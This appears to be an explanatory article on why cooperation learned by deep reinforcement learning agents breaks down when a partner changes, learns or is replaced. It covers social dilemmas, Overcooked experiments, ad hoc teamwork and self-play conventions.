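# Why cooperation learned by deep reinforcement learning breaks down when a partner changes or is replaced during play

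## Partners that change, and the games in which this is tested

Deep reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and its neural network gradually learns to favour the actions that brought more reward. Several agents in the same game can learn to cooperate, for example by sharing the work in a kitchen or leaving enough apples on the trees for more to grow. But the cooperation often depends on the partner the agent learned it with. A partner is any other agent or person in the game whose choices affect the agent's reward (researchers also write co-player, teammate, peer or opponent). When the partner changes its strategy, keeps learning or is replaced, the agent and its current partner may suddenly do badly at a game that each can play well.

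### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, write the agent's goal as the largest possible expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The rule that turns what the agent has observed into a choice of action is its policy. An episode is one run of the game from its starting state to its end.

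One common way to learn a policy goes through a quantity Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and plays well from there on. After every step the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate (the reward r just received plus the best value available in the new state s′) and the old one, and α sets how far the agent moves towards the new estimate. A deep Q-network computes Q with a neural network and learns from stored past steps. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, changing the network's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable.

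The weights usually stay fixed after training, so the agent can adjust to a new partner only through the context, a summary of past interaction that the network takes as input along with the current observation. The agent could instead train further with each new partner, but *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this often takes thousands or even millions of recorded games. There is no time for that when a partner changes halfway through a single game.

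### Social dilemmas and common-payoff games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets a higher reward by defecting whatever its partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects). Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives general conditions for such dilemmas. Mutual cooperation must bring a higher reward than mutual defection, than being the lone cooperator, and than the average of exploiting and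 being exploited (here 3 against 2.5). Players must also have a motive to defect, either greed, because exploiting a cooperator brings the highest reward, or fear, because a lone cooperator does worse than a player in mutual defection. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. Stag Hunt has only fear, so a player who trusts its partner to cooperate has no reason to defect, but replacing that partner with a stranger may be enough to give it one.

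When the game is repeated, cooperation can become the best choice, but only against some partners, so an agent needs to know which partner it has. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move. Against it, steady cooperation earns 3 a round, steady defection earns 5 once and 1 from then on, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 in turn, or 2.5 on average. For an agent that cares enough about later rounds (γ above two thirds, with these payoffs), cooperation is therefore the best response to tit-for-tat, meaning the policy that earns the most against it. The best response to a partner that always defects is to defect, which earns 1 a round. Defection is also the best response to a partner that always cooperates, and it earns 5 a round.

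In richer games no single button means "cooperate". Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperativeness belongs to whole policies, and they built small grid worlds to study it. Three later games of this sort recur in the research on changing partners:

- In the Coin Game a red and a blue player move about a grid on which red and blue coins appear. Any coin pays its collector 1, but a coin of the other player's colour costs that other player 2. If both grab everything, gains and losses cancel out on average; if each keeps to its own colour, every coin is clear profit.
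- In Harvest a group of players picks apples, which regrow faster the more apples remain nearby. A patch that the players strip bare stays bare.
- In Cleanup apples grow only while somebody clears waste from a river, and the cleaner earns nothing for the work.

Overcooked, the most common test of cooperation without a conflict of interest, is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. Two cooks share a kitchen, carry ingredients to a pot, and plate and deliver the soup before time runs out. In Wang and colleagues' version, each delivered soup earns 20 points. Neither cook can gain at the other's expense, so failures come from miscoordination. For example, both cooks may fetch onions while nobody fetches a plate, or they may meet head-on in a corridor one square wide. How much this matters depends on the kitchen's layout. In the Asymmetric Advantage layout, one cook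 stands next to stations such as the onions and the pot while the other has to walk a long way round, which pushes the pair towards fixed roles.

A fall in score therefore means different things in the two kinds of game. If an Overcooked team stops delivering soups after a competent new cook arrives, coordination has failed. But an agent that stops cooperating after a defector arrives in the prisoner's dilemma may be responding correctly.

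### What changes in the partner, and when

A partner may change its strategy without being replaced. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019) put two predators on a grid with several motionless prey. The hunt succeeds only if both predators seize the same prey, and a predator that has seized one cannot let go. One predator is a scripted partner that heads for one prey but may switch to another during the hunt. If the other predator doesn't notice the switch, the two can end up holding different prey until time runs out.

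A partner may also keep learning. Leibo and colleagues trained two deep Q-networks simultaneously in Gathering, a game where players collect apples and can use a beam to temporarily remove each other from play. Each network treats the other player as part of its environment, so as one learns, the other's environment slowly changes. Such gradual change is partner drift, while an abrupt change of policy is a partner switch.

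A different partner may also take over during play. In *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), each group of teammates plays for a random length of time. Then a new group, possibly of a different size, replaces it and the game continues.

An agent that cannot see who its partner is has little evidence of whether the old partner has changed strategy or a new one has arrived. The one difference is that a new partner does not remember earlier rounds. For example, a tit-for-tat player that the agent has just cheated will defect next, while a new tit-for-tat player will start by cooperating.

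A partner playing tit-for-tat does not count as a changed partner, because its moves vary with the agent's moves but its policy stays the same. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) gives the similar case of a flock whose members respond to the agent by following a fixed rule.

The literature is less precise about when the partner changes. The change can come within an episode. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) replaces the agent's partner in Overcooked at step 1,200, halfway through the episode. The agent is not told about the change and has to infer it from the partner's behaviour, in a kitchen that may still contain the old partner's half-finished work. A version of the agent whose inference method assumed a single partner type for the whole episode scored lower in the second half than the version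 that allowed for a switch.

A partner can also change between episodes. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), a new set of teammates joins at the start of every episode. The game returns to its starting state before the new teammates act, and a designer can clear the agent's memory at the same point. But some agents need their memory of earlier episodes. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues train an agent to play several episodes in a row with the same partner and to work out the partner's strategy from what it observed and did in all of them. If the partner changes between two of those episodes, part of the agent's memory describes the previous partner.

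Finally, the partner can differ between training and testing but stay the same throughout the test. Wang and colleagues point out that agents trained in self-play, with copies of themselves, often learn habits that fail with unfamiliar partners. In the main test of their own agent, it plays with unfamiliar partners but starts with an empty context, so it has no record of an earlier partner that could mislead it.

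These timings make different demands on an agent, so success at one is weak evidence of success at another. For example, *ReCollab* (2025) describes an Overcooked agent that watches an unknown teammate for the first 20 of 400 steps, classifies it with the help of a large language model, and selects a policy to match. The agent selects only once per episode, because repeated switching made it unstable. It may do well with strangers, but it could not choose again if the teammate changed at step 200.

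Some experiments time partner changes differently in training and evaluation. Zhang and colleagues keep the teammate's type fixed within each training episode and introduce sudden changes only in evaluation. The agent then faces such changes for the first time, perhaps with an unfamiliar partner. If its reward falls, the fall alone does not show whether the sudden change or the unfamiliar partner caused it.

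### What counts as collapse

Cooperation collapses when reward or the rate of cooperation falls well below what an informed agent could achieve with the new partner. An informed agent knows the partner's new policy from the moment of the change. A drop that even an informed agent could not avoid does not count as a collapse.

Suppose that the prisoner's dilemma runs for 100 rounds, and that after round 50 a partner that always defects replaces a tit-for-tat player. Even an agent that knows about the switch drops from 3 points a round to 1. That drop is unavoidable, so it doesn't count as a collapse. An agent does collapse if it keeps cooperating, because it scores nothing in the last 50 rounds, when it could have scored 50 points by defecting.

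The result is less obvious when the partners come in the opposite order. The agent first learns to defect against the defector and earns 1 point a round. When tit-for-tat replaces the defector, the agent keeps defecting. It collects 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 49, for a total of 54, where steady cooperation would have earned 150. A comparison of its reward before and after the change would miss this loss of nearly two thirds, because the reward did not drop.

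Experiments can approximate the informed agent. *ReCollab* includes an "Oracle" that knows the teammate's true type from the first step, and a "Static" agent that plays one default policy whatever the teammate does. The Oracle is only as good as the response it has available for each type, so its score may underestimate what was possible. An agent that isn't told the teammate's type needs some steps to work it out, so a short drop in performance after a switch is to be expected. How long a drop is tolerable depends on how recovery is measured, and researchers have used several measures.

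### Ad hoc teamwork

Researchers in ad hoc teamwork have studied unfamiliar partners the longest. Their field concerns agents that must cooperate with teammates they have never met, as in a pick-up football match among strangers, the usual illustration. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the field to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and to the formal definition that Stone and colleagues gave in 2010. Mirsky and colleagues list three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand; it can influence what its teammates do but cannot change their policies; and everyone shares a common objective, even if some also have aims of their own that do not conflict with it. The last assumption excludes the prisoner's dilemma, which is one reason why work on changing partners in social dilemmas has developed largely separately.

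Many ad hoc agents model a teammate as one of several types, each a complete policy, and keep a probability for each type. Whenever the teammate acts, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have acted that way, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It then chooses actions that suit the most probable type or a mixture of types.

Mirsky and colleagues write that researchers typically assume a teammate's type does not change over time. In 2019, Ravula and colleagues wrote that all past work shared this assumption, which seems too strong, because their own literature review mentions an exception, a 2017 paper on detecting drift in a partner's behaviour. Teammates that learn had received even less attention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) lists them among the cases that researchers do not usually address, and Mirsky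 and colleagues judged that existing methods, with one notable exception, were not designed for them.

Work on sudden changes has increased since then, but it has not always taken earlier studies into account. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored teammates that change policy within an episode. Ravula's predators had changed policy within an episode four years earlier, though the predator that had to adapt to them planned its route with a search algorithm rather than learning it from reward.

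## How training assumes a partner that stays the same

Researchers designed Q-learning for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. The algorithm also runs without changes in a two-player game, because each agent can treat the other as part of its environment. This simplification introduces no error while the other player's policy stays the same. A short derivation shows why, and which quantities change when that policy changes.

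### The partner as part of the environment

A Markov game is the usual model of several agents in one environment. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) defines it by its states, players, set of actions for each player, transition function and rewards. With one agent and one partner, T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a and the partner takes action b. The agent's reward is r(s, a, b).

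The agent controls only a. The partner picks b with probability ψ(b | s), where ψ is its policy. If ψ is fixed, the agent can average over everything the partner might do:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ψ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

R(s, a) = Σ_b ψ(b | s) r(s, a, b)

The partner's action has dropped out of the left-hand sides. P and R describe a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem, and the best the agent can do from each state satisfies

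V(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where V(s), the value of state s, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if a partner cooperates with probability p regardless of earlier moves, the agent earns an average of 3p for cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p for defecting. A tit-for-tat partner copies the agent's previous move, so the state has to include that move. The agent can earn 3 or 5 after cooperating, but only 0 or 1 after defecting. In general, the state must contain everything that the partner's policy depends on. If it does, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues are right that single-agent algorithms suffice when the partner doesn't learn.

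An agent never has to compute these sums. Q-learning corrects its estimates with the observed reward and next state, which the partner's action has already influenced. Over many games the corrections average out to R and P. The assumption of a fixed partner is easy to overlook because ψ appears nowhere in the algorithm.

If the partner changes its policy, the states, the actions, T, r and γ stay the same, but P and R change. V therefore changes too, and the best action may change in every state. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly notes that an agent's expected return can change even when the game and the agent's own policy do not.

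Assuming a fixed partner causes problems even during training if both players learn. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to favour scissors, the first adapts in response, and their strategies may never settle. Deep Q-networks also learn from stored steps, and those stored before the partner changed are samples of an R and a P that no longer apply.

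Papoudakis and colleagues describe one remedy, a centralised critic, which is a value network that receives every player's observations and actions during training. Because the critic's inputs include the partner's action, a change in how often the partner takes each action no longer looks like a change in the rules. This solves only part of the problem, since the critic also estimates future rewards, which still depend on the partner's policy. The critic is also not used after training, when the agent acts on its own policy alone.

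### A partner that may switch

The value equation can allow for a switch. Suppose that the partner follows ψ, and that after each step it changes for good to another policy, ψ′, with probability h. Suppose also that the agent learns of the change immediately. (If it has to infer the change from the partner's moves, its belief about the partner becomes part of the state.) Let V be the value of a state before the switch and W its value with the new partner. Then

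V(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) ( (1 − h) V(s′) + h W(s′) ) ]

R and P are still averages over the old partner's actions. W satisfies the ordinary equation from before, but with averages over the new partner's actions.

Training with a partner that never switches means setting h to 0. W then disappears from the equation, so the agent's policy would be the same no matter how much reward it would lose after a switch. The agent doesn't learn how to act with a new partner, or how to avoid positions beforehand that would be bad with one. For example, if a cook's partner always brings the plates, training doesn't discourage the cook from leaving them all on the partner's side of the kitchen.

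Even a small per-step switch probability h matters in a long game. If h is 0.5%, the chance of at least one switch in a 400-step game of Overcooked is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Training with partners that switch too often could also destroy the cooperation it is meant to protect. If a tit-for-tat player has a probability h of turning into a constant defector each round, an agent's cooperation is less likely to be returned, and the condition for steady cooperation becomes γ(1 − h) > 2/3. For an agent with γ = 0.9, steady cooperation stops being the best response once h exceeds about 26%. The agent then does better by defecting every other round, even while its partner is still playing tit-for-tat.

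*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* allows for changes in the partner's strategy through its inference method, a variant of the fixed-share algorithm that handles a limited number of changes per episode. If the partner's strategy is new, the method guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training. That guarantee may be weak if no training strategy was close to the partner's.

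### States that training never reaches

Suppose an agent bases each move on both players' previous moves, trains with tit-for-tat and always cooperates. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so every round leaves the agent in the same state, in which both players have just cooperated. It never reaches the state in which it cooperated and its partner defected.

An agent gets no direct training in a state it never visits. The policy gradient, in the form that Yuan and colleagues give, is an average over states, weighted by how often the agent's policy visits them, so an unvisited state contributes nothing. Q-learning has the same limitation, since it is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If the agent stored its policy in a table, the entry for the unvisited state would keep its starting value. In a neural network, training on other states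 also changes the output for the unvisited one, but no reward received there has corrected that output.

In the earlier 100-round game, where constant defection replaces tit-for-tat after round 50, this agent would have 150 points at the switch. It would still cooperate in round 51 and earn nothing. Its score in the remaining rounds would depend on what it happens to do in the unfamiliar state.

| Agent's behaviour from round 52 | Points in rounds 51–100 | Total |
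|---|---|---|
| Keeps cooperating | 0 | 150 |
| Picks a move at random each round | 24.5 on average | 174.5 |
| Defects every round | 49 | 199 |

An informed agent would earn 200, so reacting one round late costs only a single point.

Exploration makes the problem worse when tit-for-tat is the only training partner. If the agent defects once by chance, tit-for-tat defects in the next round. If the agent cooperates in that round, it reaches the missing state, in which it has just cooperated and its partner has just defected. Tit-for-tat will cooperate next, so the agent's best move is to cooperate too. Exploration therefore trains the agent to forgive defection, which is right with tit-for-tat but earns nothing against a partner that always defects.

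A longer memory would let the agent distinguish defections it provoked from those it didn't. But tit-for-tat never defects unprovoked, so however long the agent explores, it will see an unprovoked defection only if it plays a different partner.

### Four assumptions

The simplest kind of training makes four assumptions about the partner, and an experiment can drop one of them while keeping the others.

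| Assumption | In the equations | A partner that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trains with one partner policy | ψ is the same in every training episode | A stranger with a different policy |
| The partner is fixed within each episode | h = 0 | A cook who changes roles halfway through a game |
| The partner does not learn | ψ does not depend on earlier episodes | A partner that updates its policy after every game |
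| The partner does not respond to the agent | ψ ignores the agent's earlier moves | A tit-for-tat player |

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) train agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The agent fires the main engine while its partner controls the side thrusters. The paper's own method uses 45 training partners with simulated human limits, such as slow reactions and imprecise perception. This drops the assumption of a single training policy, but the agent still meets only one partner per episode, and the partners' policies do not change.

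Simmons and colleagues froze the partners because, when both sides learn together, each faces a changing environment, and the pair may settle on conventions that no stranger knows. Some learning-aware methods instead build the partner's next learning step into the agent's objective. The partners in this study also observe only the physical state of the craft, not the agent's actions, though they still react when the agent's thrust changes the craft's speed. A partner with a perfect view of every action would respond faster than any person, and the agent might rely on help that people can't give. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that people, unlike these partners, adapt to their partners over time and would see the engine's exhaust.

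Even with a larger pool of training partners, the agents' performance depended on how those partners were produced. Two comparison methods also used 45 partners each. One drew them from a population of agents trained against each other, the other from self-play agents saved at three levels of skill. When the agents were tested with partners from the other procedures, their average return fell by 34.9 points (from 277.9) for the first method and 47.6 points (from 280.1) for the second. The partner changed between training and testing, not during play. Agents trained with human-like partners improved with other kinds, from 203.4 to 266.6. But human-like partners were the hardest for every agent, so this comparison favors the agents trained with them. With the same unfamiliar partners, the three methods did about equally well.

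A varied pool of partners can also produce an agent that plays the same way with everyone. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) states that a single best response to a whole population tends to be a "static generalist policy". Suppose half the training partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect. Over 100 rounds, an agent that ignores its partner's moves can average little more than 150 points. An agent that cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for good, earns 300 with tit-for-tat and 99 with a defector, an average of 199.5. Variety in training makes the second policy worth learning, but the agent also needs a way to record what its partner did.

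An agent that assumes its partner won't respond to its actions will defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even if the partner's strategy never changes. Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, counts how often the partner has taken each action and treats these frequencies as fixed probabilities. If p is the estimated probability that the partner cooperates, then with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting appears to earn 1 + 4p and cooperating only 3p. Defecting looks better for every value of p, so the agent defects even against tit-for-tat, because its model leaves out the partner's retaliation.

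### Five ways to deal with a changing partner

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish partners that don't adapt, partners that adapt slowly (with a limit on how much their policy can change between rounds), and partners that adapt drastically. They also sort learning algorithms into five classes, in order of sophistication, and illustrate each with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Q-learning and fictitious play are among the algorithms that *ignore* the problem. In the survey's example, the partner at first defects at random three times out of four, and the agent learns the best response to that behavior. When the partner switches to tit-for-tat, the learned response is no longer optimal.

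Algorithms that *forget* let new observations replace old ones. WoLF-PHC, an extension of Q-learning, does this by adjusting its learning rate during play. Such methods need little prior knowledge of the partner, but they may take a long time to converge.

An agent that *responds to target opponents* prepares for a particular kind of partner. For instance, it may assume that its partner switches at random between a few known strategies, such as tit-for-tat and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. This assumption is close to the equation with h, except that the partner can switch repeatedly and the agent has to work out the partner's current strategy. If the partner adopts a strategy outside the known set, the agent's policy will be suboptimal after most switches.

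Agents that *learn opponent models* start without such a set. They build a model of the partner's current strategy, compute a response to it, and can store the model in case the strategy returns. This works only if the partner stays the same long enough for the agent to learn the model.

Finally, agents with a *theory of mind* assume that the partner is reasoning about them. This can require a lot of computation. In one formal version, an agent that considers M models at each of ℓ levels of reasoning must solve on the order of M^ℓ planning problems.

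Many of these algorithms keep learning during play, but a deep network with fixed weights can stop relying on data from an old partner only by discounting part of its context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys such agents in changing environments generally and classifies the changes by what changes, how the change unfolds and how well the agent can observe it. In a stationary task, a longer context usually gives the agent more evidence. After a change, old records can mislead the agent, though they may become useful again if the earlier conditions return.

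### How far the best response moves

An agent's best policy can stay the same when its partner changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting remains the best response when a partner switches from always cooperating to always defecting.

For small, smooth changes, Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, calculate how far the best response moves. They describe the partner's behaviour by a number κ, for example its aggressiveness, and the agent's policy by its weights θ. At the best weights for the current partner, the gradient of the expected return is zero. If the weights are to remain the best ones as κ changes, the gradient has to stay at zero, which gives

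S = −H⁻¹M

The policy sensitivity S is the rate at which the best weights change with κ. H is the curvature of the return around the best weights, and M is the rate at which the gradient shifts as the partner changes.

With a single weight, H = −2 and M = 1 give S = 0.5, so a change of 0.1 in the partner moves the best weight by 0.05. If the peak is ten times flatter (H = −0.2), the same change moves the best weight by 0.5. An agent that keeps its old weight loses about (MΔκ)²/(2|H|), where Δκ is the size of the partner's change. This is 0.0025 for the sharp peak and 0.025 for the flat one. Halving the partner's change quarters the loss, so small drifts do little harm unless the peak is very flat or M is large.

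Shi and colleagues tested the method in a pursuit game. The agent controls two attackers, one of which carries a key, and its opponent, a defender, has to guess which. κ sets how strongly the defender relies on its guess. The defender changed between training and the new environment, not within an episode. Across six such changes, shifting the policy by SΔκ raised its average return by 0.21 to 0.66 over the unshifted policy, before any further training. The method requires the old and new values of κ and a model of how the defender affects the game, neither of which is available to an agent that meets an unknown partner halfway through an episode.

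The formula also follows only one peak, so it doesn't capture the jump in the best response when another peak becomes higher. For example, suppose a partner copies the agent's last move with probability q and does the opposite otherwise. With q = 1 it plays tit-for-tat, and with q = 0.5 its moves don't depend on the agent. In a long game, steady cooperation averages 3q a round, steady defection averages 5 − 4q, and alternating between the two averages 2 + q/2. Steady cooperation is the best response only while q is above 0.8.

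If q falls from 0.81 to 0.79, the best response changes from cooperating every round to cooperating every other round. But an agent that keeps cooperating every round loses only 0.025 points a round, so a large change in the best response doesn't necessarily mean a large loss. If q falls to 0.5, steady cooperation earns 1.5 points a round, half what the agent could get by defecting.

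## Coordination habits that fit only the training partner

Many common-payoff games have several equally good conventions, which are ways to coordinate that work only if both players follow them. An agent trained in self-play settles on one convention and gets no practice with the others. Its score can therefore fall to zero with a new partner who follows a different convention, even if that partner is as good at the game as the old one.

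### Two ways to run a kitchen

Suppose a left cook and a right cook share a kitchen for one 400-step game of Overcooked. Each cook does one job for the whole game, either loading (carrying onions to the pot) or serving (plating the soup and delivering it). If they choose different jobs, they deliver ten soups and earn 200 points.

| | Right cook loads | Right cook serves |
|---|---|---|
| **Left cook loads** | 0 | 200 |
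| **Left cook serves** | 200 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the left cook loads and q the probability that the right cook loads. The expected score is

J = 200 [ p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q ]

Policy-gradient training moves each probability in the direction that raises J:

∂J/∂p = 200(1 − 2q)

∂J/∂q = 200(1 − 2p)

At p = q = 0.5 both slopes are zero and the pair averages 100 points, but this balance is unstable. If chance moves p to 0.52 early in training, the slope for q becomes −8 and the right cook starts to load less often. That makes loading the better choice for the left cook, so p rises and q falls until the left cook always loads and the right cook always serves. If chance moves p to 0.48 instead, they end up with the opposite jobs and the same 200 points.

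If the right cook is replaced by one that learned to load in a second training run, the new pair scores zero, because both cooks bring onions to a full pot and neither fetches a plate. Yet the newcomer also earns 200 points with its own copy. If a single network controlled both cooks in each run, each network learned both jobs, but only one job for each side of the kitchen.

The reward does not discourage this. J is calculated only with the training partner, a right cook that always serves (q = 0), so it leaves out the result with a right cook that loads. The reward even penalizes flexibility, because a left cook that serves in 1% of games lowers the average score from 200 to 198.

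Varied partners would help the left cook only if it responds to them. If the right cook loads in half of all games, a left cook that watches for 40 steps and then takes the free job scores about 180 points on average, compared with 100 for one that ignores its partner.

### Overcooked in 2019

Self-play had already produced very strong players of Go and StarCraft. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that competition hides the harm done by an agent's wrong expectations about the other player. In their competitive example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it expects 8 points and gets 1, the worst possible outcome, when its partner makes the mistake. They also mentioned agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and used the hint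 "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no human player would guess.

To test the argument, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked with five kitchens, including Asymmetric Advantages. Of the other four, Cramped Room makes collisions likely, and Coordination Ring requires the cooks to agree on which way round to walk. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the efficient plan is to pass onions across a counter.

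Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play and others in a population, where agents train in changing pairs and altered copies of the best replace the worst. They trained a third kind with an imitation of a human player. For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between two people, split the games into two sets, and trained a network on each set to predict what a person would do next. They used one network as the training partner and kept the other, the "proxy human", for testing. The partner therefore changed between training and testing, but the proxy's policy stayed the same throughout each 400-step test.

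The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match even an agent that imitated people. The agents trained with a human model did much better with the proxy human. Population training, which was meant to make agents more robust, didn't solve the problem, perhaps because agents that learn together can also settle on shared habits.

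Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with only one kind of agent. The agents trained with a human model outscored the other two kinds in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Their advantage was smaller than it had been with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adjusted to the agents' habits during play, which the proxy could not do.

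In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so when a person decided to fill the bottom one, the agent stood waiting at the top. In the Coordination Ring layout, self-play and population agents usually expected players to move in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues report these behaviors as observations, not measurements, but they are what one would expect from agents that had only met partners with the same habits.

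Another explanation is that imitation partners behave more randomly than trained agents, so an agent training with them sees more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was probably not the main cause, partly because planning agents, which can act sensibly in any state, showed the same broad pattern. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance, and proposed training a single agent on many kitchens.

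### More partners and more kitchens

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that Jha and colleagues trained a self-play agent on many computer-generated kitchens in 2025, and that it coordinated better with people it had never met. Some of the failures in 2019 may therefore have come from training on too few situations.

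Agents can still form conventions that fit only their training partner, even when they train on many versions of a task. Zhang and colleagues used a foraging game with two goals, in which two agents earn a reward only if they stand on the same goal. Agents that had trained in self-play with many goal positions handled new positions well, but scored lower with partners from other training runs. The researchers therefore trained another agent with a collection of such partners, saved at early, middle and late stages of training. When both the partners and the goal positions were new, the self-play agent earned about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners.

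They also had 73 people play 200-step games with six kinds of agent in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Their agent scored highest, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of its rivals had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. More varied behavior among its training partners doesn't explain this result. On a scale where 0 means that all partners act alike, its training partners measured 0.299 across the five original kitchens, against 0.309 and 0.429 for two of the rival methods. The variety of kitchens and an extra training task, predicting the next state of the game, probably both helped. Without that task, the agent coordinated less well with partners from other training runs.

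In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) aimed for variety in roles instead. A large language model describes different styles of play, such as bringing only onions, and writes a program for each. The agent then trains with these programs. When the training set had only one or two distinct programs, every agent failed completely with at least one unfamiliar partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst partner rose to as much as 39 points.

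Each test partner followed a script that people had specified in advance, and kept to it for the whole episode. Teiletche and colleagues counted how often the agent did each part of the work. The table gives averages per episode for three ways of training the agent. The first paired it with partners from separate self-play runs. The second, CoMeDi, paired it with partners trained to score badly with one another so that they would develop incompatible conventions. The third paired it with the programs.

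| Agent's training | What the test partner does | Onions the agent loads | Soups the agent serves | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play partners | Loads and starts the pot | 0.00 | 5.55 | 242 |
| Self-play partners | Plates and serves | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| CoMeDi | Loads and starts the pot | 0.59 | 1.91 | 81 |
| CoMeDi | Plates and serves | 12.83 | 0.00 | 141 |
| PopGen programs | Loads and starts the pot | 0.23 | 8.14 | 341 |
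| PopGen programs | Plates and serves | 5.18 | 0.00 | 53 |

The agent trained with self-play partners kept to serving even when its partner already filled that role. It stayed out of the partner's way but did almost nothing, fetching a plate about once in 20 episodes while the pot stayed empty. Another partner brought onions but never started the pot. With that partner, the agent fetched more than 22 plates per episode and didn't start the pot either.

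The agent learned only to serve because its self-play partners already loaded the pot. Fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of the partners' recorded actions, and deliveries rounded to 0% for all 20. In this version of the game every step earns some reward, so a pair could presumably collect points without finishing a soup. But partners that never learned to deliver soup are a poor model of competent cooks with their own convention. The kitchen counts are therefore better evidence of a rigid role than of a clash between two good conventions.

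A simpler game in the same study is closer to the two-cook example. Two players earn 2 points if they meet at the same landmark, out of four equally good ones. Each self-play policy mostly went to one landmark, and a set of four policies covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. Teiletche and colleagues call this a collapse, but four independent random choices would cover about 2.73 on average. The choice of landmark looks as arbitrary as the choice of which cook loads.

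### Is the new partner simply worse at the game?

People play Overcooked less efficiently than trained agents, and a weaker partner would lower any team's score. To account for this, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy human itself, which makes it a good stand-in for an agent that knows how its partner plays.

The gold standard earned less with the proxy than self-play agents earned with their copies, which shows that the proxy's weakness lowered scores. But self-play agents scored well below the gold standard when paired with the same proxy, and the proxy's weakness can't explain that gap because both had the same partner.

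PopGen's results support the same conclusion. The serving partner earned 0 with one agent and 141 with another, so it wasn't simply bad at the game. The loading partner did better with the agent trained on self-play partners (242) than with CoMeDi's (81), though these averages come from five runs and have standard errors of 117 and 44. No ranking of the two partners by skill fits both comparisons.

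The landmark game requires little skill, since a partner only has to walk to a landmark. The agent trained with self-play partners earned the full 2 points with a partner that chose the landmark nearest to the agent, but averaged 0.8 with one that always headed for the landmark farthest from itself. Scores with the second partner varied a lot between runs (the standard error was 0.49).

In Zhang and colleagues' foraging game, self-play agents lost reward when paired with new partners that were trained by the same method and differed only in their random starting point. This is the clearest evidence that the agents' habits fit only their training partners, because there is no reason to expect the new partners to be less skilled on average.

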